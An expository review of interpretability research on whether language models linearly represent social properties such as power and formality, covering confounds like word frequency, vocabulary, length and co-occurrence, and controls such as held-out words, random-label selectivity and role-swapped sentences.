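Language models show some of the overlap found in human ratings, at least in their vectors for single words. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, studied 28 scales such as kind–cruel, soft–hard and foolish–wise. They used ratings of 301 words from a survey of 1,750 Americans. For each scale, they averaged the vector differences between ten pairs of opposites, using static embeddings (the vectors a model assigns to words before its first layer) rather than activations. Their main results come from three Gemma-3 models with 1, 12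 and 27 billion parameters. Llama and Qwen models showed similar but somewhat weaker patterns.

The words' scores along the 28 directions correlated with the human ratings at 0.3 to 0.7. Many pairs of directions were almost perpendicular, but many others had cosines between 0.1 and 0.3. These overlaps resembled those in the human data. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the cosine between two directions correlated at 0.76 with the correlation between people's ratings on the same two scales.

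Kozlowski and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the 28 scores and found that three components accounted for 40 to 55 per cent of the variance. If the scores had been uncorrelated and had equal variance, three components would have accounted for only about 11 per cent. The scales therefore overlap considerably, but about half of the variance lies outside the three components.

The components of the human survey ratings broadly matched three that psychologists have found since the 1950s: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). The second component in the survey ran from "lazy" and "soft" to "sword" and "army". Gemma's first and third components were similar to evaluation and activity, but its second was closer to vibrancy, running from "plain" and "slow" to "spicy" and "fiery". So the component most closely related to power in people's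 ratings had no clear counterpart among Gemma's top three.

The number of components also depends on what researchers ask about. Relationships needed five dimensions, while single words needed three. Equality explained the least variance of the five, so a three-component summary of relationships might well leave it out. Similarly, if power accounts for little of the overall variation in a model, the model could appear to have only a few general social axes even if it represents power accurately.

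Scores can also be correlated when the directions don't overlap. In the unbalanced example above, the true power and formality directions are perpendicular, but the scores along them have a correlation of 0.6, and principal component analysis would put 80 per cent of the variance in a single component. The cosines that Kozlowski and colleagues report are therefore important, because they show that the directions themselves overlap, not just the words' scores along them.

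They also tested whether the overlaps affect the model's answers. They moved a word's vector along one of the 28 directions by 35 per cent of the vector's length, then rescaled it to its original length. They then asked the model, for example, whether it associated the word more with "kind" or "cruel". Moving "winter" towards "beautiful" also made the model more likely to associate it with "kind".

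Across all pairs of scales, these side effects grew with the cosine between the two directions. In the smallest model, they averaged about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs. Some such relation is guaranteed at the start, because adding c times one unit direction changes the score along another by c times their cosine. The new finding is that the effect persists through all the model's layers and appears in its answers. If the directions for power and formality had a cosine of 0.3, making a word more powerful would probably make the model judge it slightly more formal too.

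### Is the overlap a mistake?

Kozlowski and colleagues argue that the overlap reflects meaning. People tend to rate soft things as kind, so a model that kept the two scales completely separate would match human judgement less closely. As evidence, they report that whitening the word vectors lowered the average correlation with human ratings by about 20 per cent. The causal inner product, by contrast, is meant to remove these overlaps.

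Both positions are reasonable because they concern different uses. The overlaps help predict how people will rate a word, but they make it harder to change a reply's formality without changing its deference, even if they accurately reflect human associations.

Matching the average human association also doesn't show that a model can handle exceptions. Suppose a director writes "hey, got a sec?" to a trainee, who replies "I would be happy to assist." The director has more power but writes less formally. People can easily tell power from formality here, although they may associate the two in general. A model that gave the trainee a higher power score because of the formal wording would be wrong, even if its scores matched human ratings for most words. The word-vector experiments can't detect this mistake because they give each word only one vector, regardless of who is speaking to whom.

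### One direction for power, or one per setting?

Power may not have a single direction even if it is separate from formality. A model could represent rank in an office along one direction, rank in an army along another, and a parent's authority over a child along a third. The best available evidence on this comes from taxonomies, which are hierarchies of categories rather than people.

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, studied hierarchies of places, people, organizations, organisms and research topics in four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. In these hierarchies, Osaka belongs to Japan, and Babe Ruth belongs to the baseball players, who belong to the athletes. Their method, Linear Hierarchical Encoding, fits the same kind of linear map that Hernandez and colleagues used for relations, o ≈ W s + b. Here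 s is the activation for the lower item and o the activation for the category above it. Each domain and each level of the hierarchy has its own map. They then run the map backwards to get a direction for each category:

v = W⁺(o − b)

W⁺ is an approximate inverse of W. An item belongs to the category whose direction gives it the highest score. The training and test items came from different parts of each hierarchy, to avoid testing on familiar branches. For places, the training items came from Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and the test items came from Asia and Africa.

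In Llama-3.1-8B, the method's accuracy at choosing the right category ranged from 52 per cent for research topics to 93 per cent for organizations. To test whether the directions affect the model's output, the researchers subtracted the direction for an item's real category and added the direction for another. This made the new category more probable than the old one in 35 to 67 per cent of cases, depending on the domain. For example, it changed the model's answer for Hank Aaron from baseball player to soccer player, but the answer for LeBron James remained basketball player.

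Sakata and colleagues then used maps from one domain in another. Accuracy often stayed fairly high, but the interventions were much less successful, and for some pairs of domains they almost never worked. The parts of the activation space that the maps used also overlapped less between domains than within them. So information that a probe can read in several domains may not be what controls the model's output in each of them.

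The models seem to organize different hierarchies similarly without placing them along the same directions. Sakata and colleagues compared the overall shapes formed by the category directions. The average distance was 1.88 between two hierarchical domains and 4.87 between a hierarchical domain and a set of nouns from ordinary text, such as film reviews.

If social rank works the same way, a power direction fitted on office texts might still predict rank in armies or families, but steering with it might do little there. Training on several settings at once could hide the lack of a shared direction. Suppose rank in offices runs along (1, 0, 0), rank in armies along (0, 1, 0) and rank in families along (0, 0, 1). A probe trained on office and army texts would learn (1, 1, 0) and classify both correctly, but it would score every family text zero. The test therefore has to use a setting that was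 absent from the training data.

Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, also found different directions with a similar arrangement. In Gemma-2-2B, they compared words for states of water with temperatures in degrees Celsius. They represented each step, such as icy to boiling water or 1 to 100 degrees, as the difference between two vectors. Across 49 such pairs of steps, the average cosine between the two domains was only 0.07. However, the similarities among steps within one domain had a correlation of 0.62 with those in the other, compared with an average of 0.31 when words and temperatures were matched at random. Even within one domain the steps were only weakly aligned, so there was no single direction for "warmer".

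Cowley and colleagues' closest test to social relations compared five professions, matching a doctor, patient and clinic with a lawyer, client and law firm, for example. Only 2 of the 10 pairs of professions were arranged more similarly than random matching would explain. They suspect that the professions were too alike, which would make a shared arrangement hard to detect. They also acknowledge that the models may treat professions differently from the other examples in the study.

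A doctor and a lawyer correspond in role, not rank, so this result doesn't count against a shared representation of power. A more direct test would compare how the model represents the steps from clerk to manager to director and from sergeant to captain to colonel. If the ranks were arranged the same way in both settings but along different directions, a linear probe trained on one setting could fail on the other even though the model represents rank in both.

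## How can vocabulary and word frequency produce a false social axis?

A probe for rank can succeed even when the model does not represent rank. Texts written to superiors differ from texts written to subordinates in vocabulary, length and subject matter, and any such difference is a confound because the probe can detect it instead of power. A probe fitted to office ranks can also fail on military ranks even though the model represents both.

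### A few telltale words

Suppose half of a collection of emails go to superiors, and 60 per cent of those contain "sir" or "boss", while none of the others do. A rule that checks only for these two words classifies 60 per cent of the first group and all of the second correctly, or 80 per cent overall. A linear probe can learn the same rule, because the activation at "sir" reflects that word and attention can carry that information to later tokens. The probe would then misclassify an email to a friend containing "my boss is on holiday".

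Word counts alone can predict some labels very well. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports a classifier that used only a text's words and two-word phrases, without any activations. Its AUROC was 0.90 to 0.98 for toxic messages and for jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's safety rules. It did worse on sentiment, where meaning depends on combinations such as "not bad". Power labels can resemble either case. In "Yes, sir", a single word indicates the power relation, while in "Amelia supervises James" it depends on how the words combine.

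Word counts can seem less predictive than they are when the dataset is small. A classifier using word counts reached an AUROC of 0.90 for toxicity with about 5,000 labelled messages, but 0.84 with 500, of which only about 38 were toxic. With a few hundred social examples, a probe might therefore beat the word-count classifier only because that classifier had too few examples to train on.

Deleting the telltale words doesn't solve the problem either, because the remaining words can still reveal the label. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, used short stories in which a character feels one of 12 emotions. The model that wrote them was told never to use the emotion's name or a direct synonym. Barenholtz represented each story by the average of its words' static embeddings, which ignores word order, and fitted a direction for each emotion. On held-out topics, these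 directions picked out the right emotion with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88. A story about grief can mention a funeral without mentioning grief, and an email without "sir" or "boss" may still contain "approval", "permission" and "at your convenience".

### The same words in training and test

A researcher might write 40 sentences about each of 20 job titles, half of high rank and half of low rank, and then split the sentences at random into training and test sets. Almost every title in the test set will also be in the training set. The probe could learn the label for each title separately, because a space with thousands of dimensions has ample room for 20 titles. A probe that did this would score just as well if the researcher had assigned "high" and "low" to the titles by tossing a coin.

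*Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) tests whether probes for grammatical categories only recognize individual words. It assigns each word a random category, kept the same wherever the word occurs, and retrains the probe. A probe that only recognizes words would fit the random categories as well as the real ones. If a probe trained on job titles also scored high with random labels, the original score could come from memorizing the titles.

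### When rare words look formal

Formal words tend to be rarer than casual ones, and Park and colleagues found that LLaMA-2 has a direction for word frequency. Suppose a model's activations encode the logarithm of a word's frequency and nothing about formality. Suppose also that the base-10 logarithm of a word's count in the training data averages 5 for casual words (100,000 occurrences) and 4 for formal words (10,000 occurrences), and is normally distributed within each class with a standard deviation of 0.5.

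A probe with its threshold at the midpoint, 4.5, calls everything rarer "formal". Each average is 0.5 from the threshold, which is one standard deviation, so the accuracy is

Φ(0.5 / 0.5) = Φ(1) ≈ 0.84

The probe is right 84 per cent of the time, with an AUROC of 0.92, about a property that the model doesn't represent. It makes its mistakes on common formal words and rare slang. The problem is worse with sentences, because averaging the scores of four independently chosen words reduces the standard deviation to 0.25 and raises the accuracy to Φ(2), or about 98 per cent.

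The example exaggerates the usual effect of frequency, since rarity predicted formality much less well in Erk and Apidianaki's tests. But even a much weaker effect could explain part of a probe's success, especially over whole sentences.

Steering might not reveal that a probe has learned word frequency rather than formality. Adding the probe's direction could make the model write "commence" instead of "start", and a judge would rate the result as more formal. The direction would then appear to pass both the reading and steering tests, even though it controls only how rare the words are. One way to catch the mistake is to test the probe on formal and casual words of equal frequency, where it would be right only half the time.

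### What frequency did to older models

Research from 2021 and 2022 found that word frequency affects more than one direction in the embedding space. In *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) trained probes to recognize 24,000 words from their vectors in BERT. Each probe had to choose among 1,000 words after seeing one example of each. The error rate was 3 per cent for words that occurred 100 to 1,000 times in BERT's training data and 40 per cent for those that occurred more than 10 million times.

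Frequent words are harder to recognize partly because their vectors vary more from sentence to sentence. For each of 500 words, Zhou and colleagues took ten vectors from different sentences and measured the radius of the smallest sphere containing them. The radius correlated at 0.63 with the logarithm of the word's frequency. A direction based on a few sentences with "boss" could therefore be less stable than one based on a few with the rarer word "overseer", regardless of how the model represents rank.

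The same effect distorts cosine similarity. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) used 5,423 pairs of sentences that contained the same word in either the same or different senses. Frequency alone accounted for 13 to 14 per cent of the variation in the cosine between a word's two vectors, and more frequent words had lower cosines. In the tenth of pairs with the most frequent words, people judged 54 per cent to have the same meaning, while a rule based on cosine classified only 25 per cent that way.

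Such errors are hard to correct. On another dataset, a formula that used cosine similarity explained 44.3 per cent of the variation in human similarity ratings, and adding word frequency raised this to only 44.6 per cent.

In static embeddings, the effect is reversed, and frequent words tend to have higher cosines with each other. *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (Valentini, Sosa and colleagues, 2022) tested whether this reflects meaning. They shuffled all the words in Wikipedia at random, which preserves each word's frequency but destroys its contexts, and trained new embeddings on the result. Similarity still depended on frequency with all three training methods and all 78 combinations of settings.

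They then measured what this does to a social score. For a word x, they computed

cos(x, she) − cos(x, he)

so that a positive score means "more female". They trained embeddings on versions of Wikipedia from which they had removed random sentences containing "he". This lowered its frequency from about 12 million to 1 million, 100,000 and 10,000 occurrences, while "she" stayed above 3 million. Random removal should leave the kinds of sentences that contain "he" unchanged, so the scores should stay about the same.

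Some gender scores changed sign when word frequencies changed. With GloVe, "war" and "battle" scored as more female than "hostess" when "he" was rare enough in the training text. "Lioness" could score as more male than "wrestler". The scores for wealth, which compared "rich" with "poor", and for ethnicity, which compared "African" with "European", shifted in much the same way. A power score that compares "boss" with "clerk" would face the same risk if one word is much more common than the other.

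These experiments all used static embeddings or BERT, and current models may have different distortions. There is newer evidence that frequency affects whether a linear representation forms at all. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) studied 25 factual relations, such as a country and its capital or a person and their mother. The researchers fitted one linear map to each relation, as Hernandez and colleagues had done, and measured how often editing a subject's activation with the map changed the model's answer as intended.

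In the OLMo models, this success rate correlated at 0.82 with how often the subjects and their answers occurred together in the training data. The maps worked almost perfectly once the average pair had occurred together about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. The correlation doesn't prove that frequency causes the success. But if a probe finds "mother of" and not "aunt of" among celebrities, the reason may be that the training texts rarely mention celebrities' aunts.

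### Length, topic and names

Message length can also predict power. Suppose messages to superiors average 18 words and messages to subordinates 12, with a standard deviation of 4 in both groups. A threshold of 15 words classifies 77 per cent of the messages correctly. A probe at the last token could use the same cue if the activation there reflects the token's position. A probe on the average of all tokens depends on length in another way, since "sir" makes up a fifth of the average in a five-token message but only a fiftieth in a 50-token message.

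Topic is a particular problem for closeness probes. If 90 per cent of scenes between close people take place at home, and 80 per cent of scenes between strangers take place in offices, a probe that detects the setting will be 85 per cent accurate. It will classify two sisters who run a firm together as strangers, and a plumber as a close friend of the family whose sink he is repairing. Testing the probe on new scenes with the same imbalance wouldn't reveal the error.

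Names carry information about gender and ethnicity. Suppose 70 per cent of the managers in a dataset have male names, compared with 40 per cent of their subordinates. Guessing that the men are managers and the women are subordinates is right 65 per cent of the time. Weak cues like this can add up. If three independent cues are each right 75 per cent of the time, a majority vote is right 84 per cent of the time.

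Names also differ in frequency and in how a model divides them into tokens. Pythia-2.8B's tokenizer split 97 per cent of the names of places and historical figures that Barenholtz tested into more than one token. In Zhou and colleagues' 2021 experiments, the spheres around the names of African countries had on average 85 per cent of the radius of those for North American countries, and BERT was worse at distinguishing African countries from one another than European ones. If personal names follow the same pattern, a probe that appears to detect a person's rank could be detecting how common their name is in English text.

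### How far does word overlap mislead current models?

*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) uses test items made up of three sentences: an original, a paraphrase with different wording, and a distractor that reuses most of the original's words but changes its meaning. In one item, the original describes a child holding a spoon and looking at a cupcake. The paraphrase describes the same scene in a different order, while the distractor has the child holding the cupcake and looking at the spoon.

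A model passes at a given layer if the vectors for the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the vector for the distractor. If the three distances were random, it would pass a third of the time. A version for power could use "Amelia supervises James" as the original, "James reports to Amelia" as the paraphrase and "James supervises Amelia" as the distractor.

Rizwan and colleagues tested Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, before and after training to follow instructions, and two embedding models trained to place sentences with similar meanings close together. The items came from CounterFact, where mostly a name changes, as in "Justin Fleming was originally from" and "Andrew Durante is originally from", and from SugarCrepe++, which has subtler changes to objects, attributes and relations.

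Word overlap caused errors at every depth, but not equally. Performance typically dipped around the middle of the model and then recovered when vectors were averaged over all the tokens. It stagnated or improved slowly over the same layers when only the last token's vector was used. The models separated paraphrases from distractors more reliably only in the later layers, and even there they often failed on SugarCrepe++. Instruction training made little difference up to the middle of the model. The embedding models were nearly perfect on CounterFact but struggled when SugarCrepe++ changed only an attribute or a relation.

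Many social probes read activations from the weakest region, which lies about 40 to 60 per cent of the way through the models. Kialy and colleagues, for example, used layer 20 of the 42 layers in Gemma-2-9B. This region is also where linear probes had the most trouble recovering the exact input token, so failing to recover the words from a middle layer doesn't show that wording has stopped affecting the distances between sentences.

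The test measures distances between whole activations, so a single direction could still separate "Amelia supervises James" from "James supervises Amelia" even when the overall distance is small. Rizwan and colleagues also fit linear classifiers for tasks such as sorting banking questions, and those showed a similar dip in the middle layers. Neither experiment included social relations, so the size of the problem for a power probe is unknown.

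Wording also affected how changes to a model spread. Rizwan and colleagues edited 2,000 facts in Llama-3-8B and tested it on prompts about other facts. Its top answer changed on 56.6 per cent of the prompts worded like an edit and on 49.3 per cent of those worded differently. The edits did a lot of damage in both cases, but more when the wording was similar. Editing or steering a model with office sentences might likewise have larger effects on other office sentences because they share words.

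### Does context add anything to word statistics?

If models only reproduced which words occur together, their representations should resemble static embeddings. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, tested this with 23 models of 0.4 to 32 billion parameters. They put about 300 words into prompts such as "Thinking of the feelings and associations evoked by [word]". For each model, they recorded the similarity between every pair of words and measured how well these similarities matched across models.

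They compared the match between models with three alternatives. In one, they scrambled the prompts by pooling their words and reassigning them to positions at random. In the other two, they compared each language model with a static embedding, either Word2Vec or GloVe. Two models given the real prompts matched each other better than in any of the alternatives at every layer, and the advantage over scrambled prompts grew with depth. The effect size was above 0.82, where 1 is complete separation, so a randomly chosen score from the real prompts would be higher than one from an alternative at least 91 per cent of the time.

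Language models share a structure that static embeddings lack and that depends on intelligible context. Hu and colleagues conclude that co-occurrence statistics can't account for the match. Their comparison doesn't fully support this, because Word2Vec and GloVe record only which words appear near one another, while a language model can also learn from word order and longer sequences. Scrambled prompts are also unusual input, which could make models disagree for reasons unrelated to meaning.

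These findings are compatible with those of Rizwan and colleagues, because two models can represent the relations between words in context similarly and still both place "James supervises Amelia" too close to "Amelia supervises James". Hu and colleagues also chose their words by the number of close neighbours each had in Word2Vec, not by social meaning, so their result provides little evidence about power or closeness in particular.

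### How word counts can produce a hierarchy

Even a direction that survives checks for length, topic and frequency may come from the company that words keep. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, derive the geometry of taxonomies, such as animals, birds and owls, from this alone. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that words i and j appear near each other, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ the probabilities of each word. Their measure of association is

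Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

The measure is 0 if two words appear together as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they appear together three times as often. Because it compares Pᵢⱼ with PᵢPⱼ, it adjusts for how common each word is, so the argument doesn't depend on frequency.

Nava and Wyart assume that M is positive, depends only on the number of steps between two words in the taxonomy, and falls as that number grows. Counts from real text fit this assumption on average, with a roughly exponential fall. Earlier work had shown that word2vec's vectors approximately follow the main patterns (eigenvectors) in the table of M values. Under their assumption, Nava and Wyart prove that these patterns separate the broad branches of the taxonomy before the narrow ones. In their example, one pattern separates plants from animals, and later ones separate birds from fish and flowers from trees.

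The same method can produce a power axis from invented counts:

| M | captain | private | director | clerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| captain | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| private | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| director | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| clerk | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |

Words from the same setting appear together most often, followed by words of the same rank. Suppose the senior words score 1 and the junior words score −1. Multiplying the first row by these scores gives 1 − 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.7, and each of the other rows gives 0.7 times its own word's score. Rank is therefore one of the patterns in the table, with a strength of 0.7. Scoring the army words 1 and the office words −1 gives a stronger pattern, 1 + 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 1.1. The resulting vectors have an axis for setting and a weaker one for rank, although the counts contain no information about who gives orders to whom.

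The rank axis depends on "captain" appearing with "director" more often than with "clerk". If vectors reproduce this table exactly, the cosine between captain − private and director − clerk is 0.3 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4. If all four values were 0.2, the cosine would be 0, and rank would have a separate direction in each setting. Real texts could easily resemble the second case, because captains usually appear with their soldiers and directors with their staff.

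Nava and Wyart tested their theory on word2vec and on Gemma 2B's stored vocabulary vectors, using many small trees of 15 words. In both, the main patterns matched the predicted ones much better than they did after the words were shuffled. The step from a general category to a narrower one is nearly perpendicular to the general category's own direction, a result that Park and colleagues had explained by its usefulness to the model. Vectors built only from the fitted decline in co-occurrence also reproduced this result.

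The proofs apply to word2vec-style embeddings, not to language model training, and the tests left out words with several meanings. The work also concerns taxonomies, where "closer" has a clear definition, and it isn't obvious how to measure distance among social ranks. The result therefore makes it plausible that co-occurrence explains a power axis, but doesn't show that it does.

### Can an axis from word counts still be social?

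An axis that comes from word co-occurrence can still contain accurate social information. If writers mention captains with directors and privates with clerks, rank is probably part of the reason. The resulting scores would help predict which of two unfamiliar titles is more senior, and a person who learned about ranks by reading might rely on similar evidence.

The model could also use such an axis, whatever its origin. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) explains how models arrange dates and places by how often their names occur together, and adds that models use this geometry to compute their output. The quality of Merullo and colleagues' maps was closely related to co-occurrence, but the maps still changed the models' answers. Nava and Wyart write that the geometry may be useful for function but "is not driven by it".

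Word associations alone can produce impressive probe results, so a successful probe for a social axis is not enough to show that the model does any further computation. Barenholtz repeated published experiments with static embeddings in place of activations. Using only names, the embeddings explained 50 to 59 per cent of the variation in the coordinates of places and 42 to 57 per cent of the variation in historical figures' year of death. Llama-2 did considerably better, but much of its advantage came from getting the right country or century, which richer word associations could also provide. Static vectors for whole Wikipedia entries, which distinguish people and places that share a name, matched Llama-2-7B on the year of death.

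Barenholtz also separated sentences about pain from closely matched controls with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.88. He concludes that a successful probe isn't enough to distinguish a representation of a property from fixed word associations. He doesn't claim that language models contain only such associations, and his comparison doesn't apply to experiments on their behaviour.

Fixed word associations can't capture social relations that depend on word order. "Amelia supervises James" and "James supervises Amelia" have the same average of static embeddings, so no probe on that average can identify who is in charge. The same is true of "The captain obeyed the private" and "The private obeyed the captain", and an axis that always places "captain" above "private" gets one of these sentences wrong. Qin, Cohen and Reddy's experiments with family chains are stronger evidence that a model represents relations,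 because their random three-letter names have no useful associations with one another.

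## Which tests show that a social direction is real and that the model uses it?

A probe for power may have memorised words, or it may detect their frequencies or usual associations. Each of these problems would make the probe fail a different test, so a researcher can rule them out one at a time. A direction that passes every test may still have no effect on what the model writes, so the researcher also has to change the activations and check whether the output changes.

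### New words and simple baselines

The simplest test is to keep some words out of training. With 20 job titles, a researcher could train the probe on sentences about 16 and test it on the other four, then rotate the titles until she has tested all 20. A probe that had only memorised a label for each title would be right about half the time on new ones.

A probe can pass a test on held-out titles without detecting any relation between people. "Director" and "manager" occur in similar contexts, so their static embeddings are similar, and a probe trained on one title would probably classify the other correctly. To measure what context adds, a researcher can fit the same kind of probe to static embeddings, and another to word counts, using the same train-test split. If the probe on the model's activations is 88 per cent accurate and the one on static embeddings is 85 per cent accurate, context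 has added at most a few percentage points.

New texts from the same source can also share labelling habits. Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer (2026), in *Linearity of Sensitive Concepts in Language Models*, trained probes for gender, ethnicity and other identities on one dataset and tested them on others with different labelling rules. Jigsaw, a collection of online comments, marks every mention of a group, while SBIC, another collection, marks only the groups that a comment attacks. When trained on SBIC and tested on a third collection, nonlinear probes scored on average 0.14 lower than linear ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. When trained on Jigsaw, which is 10 to 20 times larger, the nonlinear probes did better, including on the other datasets. A linear probe is therefore the safer choice with only a few hundred examples.

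### Random labels and selectivity

A flexible probe can learn almost any set of labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with control tasks, the kind of test described earlier in which each word has one fixed random label. They then computed

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

Their probes identified parts of speech from the vectors of ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe was 97.2 per cent accurate on the real labels and 71.2 per cent on the random ones, so its selectivity was 26.0 points. A nonlinear probe was about as accurate on the real labels, at 97.3 per cent, but reached 92.8 per cent on the random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points.

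Suppose a probe for rank classifies 92 per cent of test sentences correctly, and the same 20 job titles appear in training and test. The researcher assigns each title a high or low rank by coin toss, retrains the probe on these random ranks, and gets 85 per cent. The selectivity is 0.92 − 0.85 = 0.07, so memorising the titles could explain most of the original score. The model may still represent rank, because a probe that detects rank when the labels are real could still memorise titles when they are random. The researcher should also repeat the coin tosses, since some random assignments will resemble the real ranks.

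Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer gave higher accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe can identify individual words more easily in the first layer.

Random labels can follow any pattern that a probe might exploit, not just words. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether copying an activation from a model's reasoning into another run will succeed. Copying succeeds more often at earlier positions, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC in a Llama model and 0.26 in a Qwen model. To test a probe for power, a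 researcher could shuffle the labels among emails of the same length or sentences built on the same template.

Accuracy on random labels can reflect more than the probe's flexibility. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that reads a property by prompting the model. The method reached 74 per cent on random labels, which made it look like the least selective, although other tests had suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the vectors. Labels that follow a simple rule need fewer bits than labels that the receiver has to memorise.

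Control tasks add little when the test words are held out of training. A probe can't predict random labels for words it hasn't seen, so its accuracy on the control task falls to chance and selectivity rises automatically. Control tasks are most useful when the same words have to appear in both training and test.

High selectivity also doesn't rule out a confound, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats it as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property. If a model encoded only word frequency, a probe could still separate formal from casual words with 84 per cent accuracy, as in the earlier example. Individual words are hard to identify from frequency alone, so accuracy on random labels would be near 50 per cent if there were many words. Selectivity would then be about 0.34, even though the model doesn't represent formality.

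### Holding word frequency constant

For single words, the simplest control is the test described earlier, which uses formal and casual words of equal frequency. For whole sentences, the researcher can match sentence length and the average log frequency of the words. But matching requires common formal words and rare casual ones. These may be untypical, so a result for them may not hold for ordinary vocabulary.

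Regression lets her keep all the words. If s is the probe's score for a word, and F is 1 for a formal word and −1 for a casual one, she can fit

s = a + b · log(frequency) + c · F

A probe that detects only frequency should have c near zero, and one that detects only formality should have b near zero.

Predicting s from log frequency alone and keeping only the remainder can remove real signal along with the effect of frequency. In the earlier example, log frequency averaged 4 for formal words and 5 for casual ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each class. Suppose a direction measures formality perfectly, with a score of 1 for every formal word and −1 for every casual one. Because frequency predicts formality, the regression removes half of the gap between the classes. The remainders average 0.5 for formal words and −0.5 for casual ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each class.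 They therefore classify only Φ(1), or 84 per cent, of the words correctly, which is no better than the pure frequency direction did before the correction.

Fitting both terms together avoids this mistake but requires more data. Frequency and formality have a correlation of −0.71 in this example, so the researcher needs about twice as many words to estimate c with the same precision. And if rarity is part of what makes a word sound formal, no correction can separate the two completely.

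### Swapping the roles

"The manager asked the intern to wait" and "The intern asked the manager to wait" contain the same words, so length, word frequency and average static embeddings can't distinguish them. The researcher could add a question that names both people, as Diego-Simón and colleagues did, and compare the probe's scores at the two names. The correct answers depend on what the probe is for:

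| Sentence | Who gives the order? | Who holds the higher post? |
|---|---|---|
| The manager asked the intern to wait. | the manager | the manager |
| The intern asked the manager to wait. | the intern | the manager |

The intern's "order" is really a request that the manager can refuse, but the label concerns only who asks whom. The output of a probe for who gives the order should change between the two sentences, while the output of a probe for who holds the higher post should not. Managers probably give most of the orders in ordinary office texts, so a "power" probe trained on such texts could have learned either property. Comparing its outputs on the two sentences would show which one it learned.

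Adding "The intern was asked by the manager to wait" and its reverse would stop the order probe from succeeding by choosing whoever comes first. Even with the roles swapped, the post probe could still succeed by detecting the job titles. To rule this out, the researcher could replace the titles with names and state the relation separately, as in "Amelia manages James. James asked Amelia to wait." Either person can be the manager and either can do the asking, which gives four versions. The post probe's output should change with the first sentence, and the order probe's output with the second.

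*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) uses a similar design for causes. It pairs each question about whether one thing causes another with the reverse question, keeps both on the same side of the split between training and test, and includes a control with shuffled labels. It also compares the probe with the model's yes-or-no answer from the same run, and concludes that models can encode the direction of a cause even when their answers don't express it. The same comparison would be useful for power, because a model could answer "Does Amelia outrank James?" wrongly even though a probe can detect the right answer.

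The researcher can then vary the formality of the wording independently:

| | Formal | Informal |
|---|---|---|
| Manager asks | The manager requested that the intern wait. | The manager told the intern to hang on. |
| Intern asks | The intern requested that the manager wait. | The intern told the manager to hang on. |

A test set can include formal and informal requests from both a manager and an intern. A formality probe should detect how the request is worded, and a power probe should detect who is asking. If all four combinations have the same number of sentences, a probe that detects only formality will be right half the time about who is asking. A harder test is to train the probe only on formal requests from the manager and informal requests from the intern, then test it on the other two combinations. A probe that had learned only formality would get every answer wrong, while one that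 had learned only who is asking would get every answer right.

### From stated facts to names and jobs

A direction should also work when the evidence for a property takes a different form. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, tested this for gender, race and social class in four models (Magistral 24B, Qwen3 14B, GPT-OSS 20B and OLMo2-1B). They trained probes on 2,500 prompts in which users stated these attributes outright, such as "I'm a woman, I'm White, I'm poor, my neighbor is rich". They then applied the same probes to prompts in which users mentioned only a name or a job.

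On the stated facts, the probes had an AUROC above 0.98 in the three larger models and above 0.92 in OLMo. They also worked on names. In Magistral, the AUROC was 0.989 for gender from first names and 0.984 for race from surnames, with US census data as the standard. In the three larger models, the gender score for 50 occupations had a rank correlation of 0.79 to 0.87 with the share of women in the job. The class score, the closest of the three to social status, correlated with hourly wages at 0.70 in GPT-OSS, but only 0.43 in Magistral and 0.40 in Qwen.

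This transfer shows that the probes had not just memorised phrases like "I'm a woman". But stereotypes in the training text could also produce this transfer. If texts about nurses usually mention women, "nurse" and "woman" will have similar representations, and a probe trained on one will respond to the other. In OLMo, whose training data is public, the gender scores of occupations correlated at 0.80 with the gender of the people who did those jobs in a sample of the data. Static embeddings can pick up the same associations, so a probe on them should be the baseline for this test too. Another useful test would use a statement like "I'm a woman and I work as a plumber", where the stated gender differs from the stereotype.

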